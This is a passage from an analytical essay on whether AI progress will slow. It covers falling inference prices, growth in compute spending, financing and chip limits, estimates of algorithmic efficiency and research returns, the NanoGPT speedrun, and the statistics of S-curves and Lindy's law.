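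This is good evidence that AI companies have not bought progress only by paying more for each hour of equivalent human work. But a model fails half its attempts at such tasks, so a business may also have to pay someone to check the results. Costs could be very different for tasks that require 99% reliability.

### Cheaper performance and more expensive records

Gundlach and colleagues measured what it cost to run three tests between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For the same score, prices fell by these factors each year:

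| Test | Subject | Yearly fall in price | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is based on 13 observations and is consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after accounting for competition and cheaper chips.

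Over the same period, the cost of running the model with the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

Higher spending accounted for about half of the measured progress on the science questions. Gundlach and colleagues found that adjusting for price cut yearly growth in the log-odds of a correct answer from 1.30 to 0.68. For mathematics, growth fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. However, the adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records on the science test, so the contribution of spending is uncertain.

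*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Its index covers models across the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates follow the best bargains. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year, or less than twofold, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Companies introduced better models at similar prices, and almost none of the decline came from price cuts on existing models. Half of the decline came in two months, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

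A price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens, so Zhu also estimated the price per completed task. He could not establish that this price had fallen, but he had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months, and his sample included only 14 of the 87 models that defined the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. Zhu writes that he cannot test that estimate with his figures, so the evidence for a rapid fall is stronger for the cheapest capable model than for the market as a whole.

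### How fast spending is growing

In early 2025 Ord cited an Epoch AI estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the reducible error halves about every 2.8 years. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, halving the error would take 4.2 years. Progress would slow even though the scaling law held exactly, because steady progress on this measure requires exponential growth in compute.

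Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they do not show how fast training budgets are growing.

Another two years or so of fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic from almost $40 billion a year to about $1 trillion. Epoch AI notes that all companies' combined capital spending on AI is only now approaching that level.

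### Money, chips, power and text

Investors have lent against future growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The terms still suggest that lenders see risk. The chip supplier Broadcom guaranteed much of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while a portion that has no guarantee and is repaid last pays 8.5%.

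The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, alongside a panel of executives from three cloud companies. It cites estimates of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of data centers and almost $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Companies that rent out computing have an interest in attracting capital. The two views are partly compatible, because a leading AI company with rapidly growing revenue and a rich supplier can borrow on better terms than a smaller cloud company.

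Chip supply is already a limit, since demand exceeds it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if its share rises. If a company started with 10% of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would own all of it in a little over five years.

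Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends existing trends in compute, power and data and examines what might interrupt them. Epoch AI expects no hard stop before 2030 for power or the other inputs, and thinks industry can probably overcome each bottleneck. This judgment is about what industry could build, and it assumes that companies and investors keep paying for it.

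Training text may run short sooner. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text, roughly 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, and a run with 100 times as much compute needs about 180 trillion. Small models trained far beyond that ratio need even more text for the same compute. Reinforcement learning depends less on this stock because the model generates its own attempts, but it needs tasks on which developers can tell success from failure.

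## Is AI research itself getting harder?

Better methods and data keep cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance, severalfold each year by most estimates, and nobody has measured a slowdown. But each further gain seems to take more research than the last. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every thirteen months. Compute also grew over that period and may account for some of the efficiency gains. There have been too few fundamentally new ideas to tell whether they are becoming rarer.

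### How fast the software improves

To estimate the pace of algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula for the error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens. They then let each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

N_eff = N × exp(a × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(b × (Y − Y0))

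Y is the year of the model, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. If b were 0.7, a billion tokens in 2023 would be as useful as two billion in 2022. Fitting the equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 showed that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP in one year takes about 4 × 10^22 three years later.

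Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, looked only at models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the results with their margins of error:

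| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Pretraining and later stages | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more compute-efficient have very wide margins of error because the data are limited. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and most tests become too easy within a few years. One common method fits a line through the few models that reached the same level with less and less compute, so a single pair of models can badly distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a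 fivefold gain every month, which compounds to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a level of performance that someone has already reached. A company can do that with little compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and distillation alone would not have produced a model better than BERT.

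The choice of performance target also affects how important better algorithms appear. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes them look unimportant, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes better algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress, because old methods might never have reached it.

Estimates can therefore agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply the compute or cost for a given result halves every six to eight months. One is for pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is for the cost of running finished models.

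Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of around tenfold a year for the true figure when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The essay also reports an objection to its author's earlier statistical model, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

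Differences in method are large enough to explain the higher figures for recent years, so those figures don't establish that progress has sped up. The threefold estimate can't rule out a slowdown either, because its formula assumes a constant percentage rate of progress from 2012 to 2023.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Estimates that AI training becomes three to ten times as efficient each year would suggest that researchers are making a great many discoveries. Even the threefold estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They trained small models with and without the best-known improvements from that period, and all of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate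 gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger training runs. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, which processes text one token after another. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. It was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level.

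They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the trend for notable AI models, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The total is the product of a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain.

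If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was one discovery whose benefit grew each year as companies spent more on compute. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an earlier Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small, fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, which is less than computer hardware did.

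The extrapolation is long, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the trends must hold across about five more powers of ten in compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the 352 figure a lot, and few people have looked for the best way to train large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

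Data may matter as much as algorithms. Epoch AI's essay cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress comes from replacing raw web text with filtered text and with examples written by other models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Counts of researchers leave out this spending, so if it produced much of the recent progress, headcounts understate how expensive each gain has become.

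### Returns to AI research

To tell whether gains are taking more effort, we need to measure both effort and progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures effort by the number of people who had published papers on a subject. It estimates r, the number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of total research. Because its model includes the exponent λ for duplicated work, r equals λ/β instead of 1/β. When progress and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of effort. The fourth column below follows from that division.

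| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | r | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6 years | 10 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

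Only the first two fields are machine learning. The solvers decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within set limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. For reinforcement learning, efficiency means fewer practice attempts rather than less compute.

An r of 1.4 still means research gets harder. If λ is 1, β is about 0.7, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 60% more research than the one before. That increase is much larger than in computer chips, where it is 15%, but far smaller than in the economy as a whole.

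If the number of vision researchers had stopped growing in 2022, progress would have slowed a great deal, even with no limit on efficiency. Until then, cumulative research doubled every 13 months, and efficiency rose 2.7-fold with each doubling. With a constant workforce, the first 2.7-fold gain after 2022 would have taken about 19 months, the second 38 months, and the third more than six years.

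These figures are rough. Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement for each field in the table, so their results depend partly on what they assumed in advance. They also counted every author equally and left out the compute used for experiments. In an earlier thesis (2020), Besiroglu also concluded that research productivity was falling in several areas of machine learning.

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, so the researchers measured effort by the number of tests per day. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year and the number of daily tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second, a method that works for steady growth, gives an r of 2.4. That is almost three times the estimate of 0.83 (standard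 error 0.15) from a model fitted to the whole history, which includes a sudden jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

For AI as a whole, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest an r between 1 and 4 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with the 1.4 for computer vision and raise it because training efficiency doesn't capture every gain. They think improvements made after pretraining could double r and entirely new abilities could double it again, though both adjustments are guesses. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which the amount of computing hardware available to researchers stays fixed. Whether r is above or below 1 matters most for forecasts in which AI systems do the research themselves.

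Newer estimates of algorithmic progress could raise or lower r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, and the number of researchers has grown as assumed, r should be about twice as high. But if much of that growth came from running the same Transformer with more compute, less of it came from research and r should be lower.

### Separating researchers from compute

The number of AI researchers and the compute they use have both grown rapidly, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In a field where researchers, compute and efficiency all double every year, past data would look the same whether the researchers were responsible for all of the progress or none of it. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, progress would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

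Erdil and colleagues show how much information this loses, using the American productivity figures that Bloom and colleagues used. The number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They add that this problem affects the ratio r less than it affects λ and β separately, but only if research effort drove the progress.

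Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, got around the problem by taking the weights from another source. They used a standard economic formula:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

In a simple model, the output of AI research depends on computing power and the number of computer scientists. American research companies spend about 80% of the value they add on staff, which under textbook assumptions gives labor a weight of 0.8. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise output by 74%, while doubling computing power would raise it by only 15%.

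Computing power has doubled roughly every two years, or 32-fold in a decade. Since 32^0.2 is 2, this growth alone would double research output every ten years. The number of AI papers and patents has grown at that rate over about five decades. Performance on AI tests has grown faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years on an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of tests. They suspect that AI has been taking a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's sales equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

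The formula describes the long trend reasonably well, but almost any combination of steadily rising quantities would. The 80% figure comes from scientific research companies in general. The same method would give compute a much higher weight at an AI company that spends more on chips than on salaries. Douglas and Verstyuk measured all private computers and all computer scientists in the United States, because no official figures exist for AI research alone. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that training compute for notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since the deep learning era began, far faster than computing in general.

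People who work on AI disagree about how much compute research needs. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever recent ideas would not exist if computing had stayed expensive, because nobody would have done the trial and error behind them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. If so, researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

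On the other side, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. Both sides could be right, depending on the idea being tested. A small test can show that a change to a Transformer saves 10% of the compute, but it may badly understate the benefit of a new design whose advantage grows with scale.

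### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, an online competition, shows what researchers can do when the hardware is fixed. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2024 using code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Competitors train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. Anyone can enter, and each record-holder publishes their code so that others can build on it.

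These are some of the records from the first eight months. Other records fell between most of the rows.

| Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Time saved | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 30% | Better settings and a newer way of encoding word order |
| Early October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters |
| Mid-October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% | Several changes to the model's design |
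| Early November 2024 | 10.8 | 8.2 | 24% | Shortcuts between layers of the model |
| Mid-November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 30% | Faster handling of long texts |
| Mid-December 2024 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% | Small changes to the design |
| Mid-January 2025 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5% | Small changes to the design and code |

Competitors made training 15 times as fast in under eight months, and no single change accounted for more than a small part of the speedup. Once the competition got going in October, the training time halved from 22 minutes to 11 in about three weeks and fell below 6 in about two more weeks, but the next halving took more than half a year. Records kept falling after January 2025, usually by a few percent or less at a time.

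This looks like diminishing returns, but many of the early gains came from methods that other researchers had already published, such as the newer way of encoding word order. Competitors could adopt these quickly, but then had to invent more of their own. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent, so the records alone don't give a value for r. Part of the gain came from code that used the chips more efficiently, which doesn't count as algorithmic progress if progress is measured in FLOP.

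Most importantly, a training run of a few minutes cannot show the benefit of an idea that helps only at large scale, so competitors would discard such an idea if it slowed down a tiny model. A change that saves 5% on a tiny model may also save nothing on a large one. Some ideas do carry over, however. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

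### Larger teams and longer reference lists

If AI researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, as Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge would predict, they should work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, checked this in 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in twelve long-established AI journals and conferences, and in 1,422 widely cited papers that their authors had posted online. The numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and they rose faster among the papers posted online, which date only from 2012 onward.

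Harrison took this as good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. Aaron Scher, who later produced MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress, disagreed. He suggested that universities now expect doctoral students to publish more papers, and that collaborating is an easy way to do it. He also suspected that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would seem to mean that ideas were getting easier to find. Harrison conceded that he had worded his conclusion too strongly, and called the results a small addition to what was already known from other fields.

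The concession seems right. Harrison did not check researchers' ages or specialization, as Jones had for inventors. He also did not limit his sample to first-time authors, and experienced researchers may collaborate and cite more than beginners. Papers are also a doubtful measure of ideas, since a researcher can split one result into three papers.

### Are fundamental ideas becoming rarer?

Some prominent researchers think that AI now needs new ideas more than it needs compute. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He argued that so much compute was already in use that another hundredfold increase would not transform AI, so the field had to return to research. In a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer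 scientist Sara Hooker argued that size has become a poor guide to performance, pointing to small recent models that outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier.

Neither argument shows that fundamental ideas have become harder to find. Sutskever mainly complains that companies stopped looking for them because scaling was a safer investment. Hooker's small models benefited from better methods and data, so they are evidence that research still produces gains.

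Evidence from computer science in general is more discouraging. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced the history of algorithm families, which are groups of methods for solving the same problem, such as sorting a list. Researchers discovered 23 new families in the 1970s and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both figures fell in later decades. Researchers may have already found the easy improvements, or some algorithms may have reached the point where mathematicians can prove that no faster method exists. Nobody has proved a similar limit for training a language model, so the slowdown may not carry over to AI.

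People differ on how many ideas in AI count as fundamental. Most would include the Transformer, though its main component, a way of letting a model focus on the relevant words in a text, had appeared a few years earlier. Training models to reason at length before they answer might be another. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. OpenAI announced its first such model seven years after the Transformer was introduced.

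Two or three events are too few to show a trend. If fundamental ideas arrived at random, once every five years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in a given five-year period and a 14% chance of none in ten years. A long gap would therefore be weak evidence that the ideas were running out. People may also recognize an important idea only years later. The Transformer's value seems to have grown with compute. If the same is true of its successor, that design could already exist in a paper that reported a modest result on a small model.

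AI may also not need many fundamental ideas. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and other areas of computing. She found that improvements tended to be small and added up to a fairly smooth curve over several years. Gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, though she warned that fast-improving areas attract more attention and so were probably overrepresented. The speedrun also advanced by small improvements, and dozens of them together made training 15 times as fast.

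Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion for language models, because the smaller improvements they tested multiplied efficiency by only 2.6. They expect future progress to depend more on new designs than on refinements of the Transformer. But they didn't test improvements in data, and Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. No successor to the Transformer had arrived either, so the most likely sources of that improvement are better data and many small advances in the later stages of training. Outsiders have fewer figures on the effort and results of this work than on any other part of AI research.

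## Can an S-curve be recognised before it bends?

Records of research effort are patchy, so forecasters often try to predict a slowdown from the shape of the performance curve. This rarely works until the curve has passed its midpoint, because early data show how fast a technology is growing but reveal very little about its ceiling. Forecasters have wrongly predicted both plateaus and continued growth. They do better when they know of a physical limit or can measure the resources that growth uses up.

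### Two curves through the same points

The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is k(1 − P/L), where P is the current level, L is the ceiling, and k is the initial growth rate, when P is close to zero. The growth rate is still 99% of k when P is a hundredth of the ceiling, and 90% when P is a tenth. To estimate the ceiling from early data, a forecaster has to detect that small shortfall while estimating k from the same data.

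The table compares five invented measurements of a technology, with errors of around 5%, to two logistic curves that both start at 1. One curve has a ceiling of 100 and an initial growth rate of 0.30 a year, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and a rate of 0.29.

| Year | Measured | Curve with ceiling 100 | Curve with ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
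| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 10 | – | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| 15 | – | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| 20 | – | 80.3 | 248 |
| 30 | – | 98.8 | 857 |

Over the first eight years the curves stay within 2% of each other, and both pass within 6% of every measurement. Their ceilings differ tenfold, but a slightly lower growth rate in one curve offsets that difference during this period. By year 20 one curve is three times as high as the other.

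Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the data cannot determine its value. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) finds that the ceiling of a logistic curve is non-identifiable when all the data come from far below it. Adding data from the middle of the curve helps, but in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) the margin of error was still extremely wide.

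### How much of the curve is enough?

Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, describes about 35,000 fits that he and Alain Debecker made to simulated data. Because the data were simulated, they knew the true ceilings and could measure the error in each estimate. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling was less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95% for much the same conditions.

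An error of 20% would satisfy most forecasters, but they can use this rule only if they know that their data cover half of the curve. To know that, they would need to know the ceiling, which is what they are trying to find. In the example above, year 8 is either a tenth or a hundredth of the way up, depending on the ceiling.

The rule also assumes that the process is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that three perfectly accurate measurements would then be enough to work out the whole curve. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve.) They also construct S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half of their ceiling and only then slow down, so the ceiling could not be predicted even from unlimited, error-free data on the first half. Real markets can behave a little like this, because the first buyers of a product are often enthusiasts,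 whose behavior may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate future growth. Modis warns that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling. He compensates by making several fits and usually keeping the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the fits kept placing the inflection point close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Someone who fits an S-curve to a growing technology every year may therefore conclude every year that it is about to slow down.

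### Plateaus that did not arrive

Forecasts of solar power show the same pattern. The International Energy Agency publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply every year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares several years of these scenarios with actual installations. In each edition's main scenario, yearly solar installations stayed at about the level at the time. Installations instead grew rapidly, and the agency raised the starting point in later editions but kept the line flat. Constant yearly additions make total capacity grow in a straight line, so each edition in effect put the inflection point in the present.

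The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook showed yearly solar additions falling to about 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic, PV Tech reports. The agency's five-year forecasts for renewable energy were also too low. Carbon Brief found in 2016 that they consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, although actual growth had risen every year for a decade. In 2021 the agency raised its forecast for that year's wind and solar growth to nearly 40% above its forecast of a year earlier, partly because it had expected the pandemic to do more damage, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

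The IEA bases its long-range scenarios on assumptions about government policy rather than only fitting curves, so the statistical bias can't fully explain its low solar projections. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the agency's most optimistic scenarios since 1993 had vastly underestimated solar power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie also guessed too low. According to PV Tech, it expected in 2019 that yearly solar installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, a level the industry passed in 2020.

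Early forecasts of Covid-19 infections were also too low. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

### Exponentials that stopped

People who extended exponential trends have made mistakes just as large. Anyone who projected the postwar growth of the airspeed record, or the growth of processor clock speeds before 2004, would have been far too optimistic. If clock speeds had kept growing at their earlier rate for another twenty years, chips would have run at roughly 700 billion steps per second, more than 100 times the speed desktop chips reached.

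Lists of failed forecasts cannot show which mistake is more common, because writers choose the examples that suit their argument. The systematic tests by Sood and colleagues and by Nagy and colleagues don't settle it either, because exponential forecasts did badly in the first and well in the second.

### Alexander's argument about timing

People often dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress with the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever, but objects that the slogan doesn't help predict when growth will stop. Growth may pass every level people are worried about before it stops.

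His examples include the solar forecasts and a Wharton team's S-curve for AI abilities. He also describes how the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in countries with falling birth rates would slow, but it continued at the same pace.

The mathematics supports Alexander's point that early data cannot show that a ceiling is near, but early data also cannot show that it is far away. He therefore needs another basis for a forecast, and he argues that the best one is an understanding of the process. For example, someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast an epidemic. For a process that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law as the default.

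### Lindy's law

Lindy's law holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss one another's careers. In the version Alexander uses, a trend of age a lasts at least t more years with probability

a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old:

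| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within the next two. Its median remaining life equals its current age, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years.

The mean remaining lifetime of a trend is infinite, because very long lifetimes are too probable. If every trend had to stop within another 100 years, the mean would be about 19 years. With a limit of 1,000 years it would be about 35, and it keeps growing as the limit rises. Alexander's phrase "on average, another seven years" can therefore only refer to the median.

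Lindy's law can refer to either the median or the mean remaining life, and the choice changes the forecast considerably. The two versions cannot both be true of the same process. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that if the mean remaining life always equals the age, the formula becomes (a / (a + t))². A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years.

Alexander's version follows from an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life, when it is a years old. The process will last at least t more years if those a years are no more than a / (a + t) of its total life. Because the moment is random, the chance of that is also a / (a + t).

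Ord derives nearly the same formula in another way. Suppose a process has the same chance of ending each year, but nobody knows that chance, and every value from zero to some maximum is equally plausible. The longer the process survives, the stronger the evidence that its yearly risk is low, even though the risk itself stays the same.

### Are trends random samples?

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that the formula holds for things picked without regard to their age, but argues that once the age is known, a forecaster should use whatever is known about how long such things last. In his view, Gott's formula is right only when nothing suggests a particular time scale.

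In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and Gott's formula gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor. Gott declined, explaining that his rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

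Gott's own tests look better. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 Broadway plays running when Gott published his argument in 1993 had closed by 2016, all within his predicted ranges. But Gott predicted only that each play would keep running for between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that range is about nine weeks to 273 years.

Ord also shows why a rule can pass such tests and still be a poor guide. If people estimated every year that their remaining life would equal their current age, half of all the estimates would be too high and half too low, yet a 60-year-old would expect to reach 120.

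Most people began asking how long AI progress would last only once AI had become a large industry, so 2026 is not a randomly chosen point in its course. If people notice trends only once they have grown large, they tend to notice them late, and Lindy's law then overestimates how long the trends have left.

### Growth that uses up its inputs

An exponential trend usually needs more of something every year, unlike a play, which can run for another seven years in the same theater. If Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled every year for seven more years, it would grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, to roughly $650 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. This growth will therefore end before Lindy's median of seven more years, although AI could keep improving afterward through better methods.

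Ord's mathematics shows that a trend's expected future depends on how its risk of ending changes with age. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to the trend's age, and only the scale of the risk is unknown, a seven-year trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, the same as in the mean version of the law. If the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, a trend's survival so far stops being a sign that it will last longer. The risk could plausibly rise this way for a trend that uses exponentially more of a limited supply.

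In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander considers the related objection that easy discoveries come first and later ones take longer. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. But then the number of researchers is another input that has to keep growing.

### When did the trend begin?

Lindy's law also needs a starting date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. His second essay lists landmarks that could serve instead:

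| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 3% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
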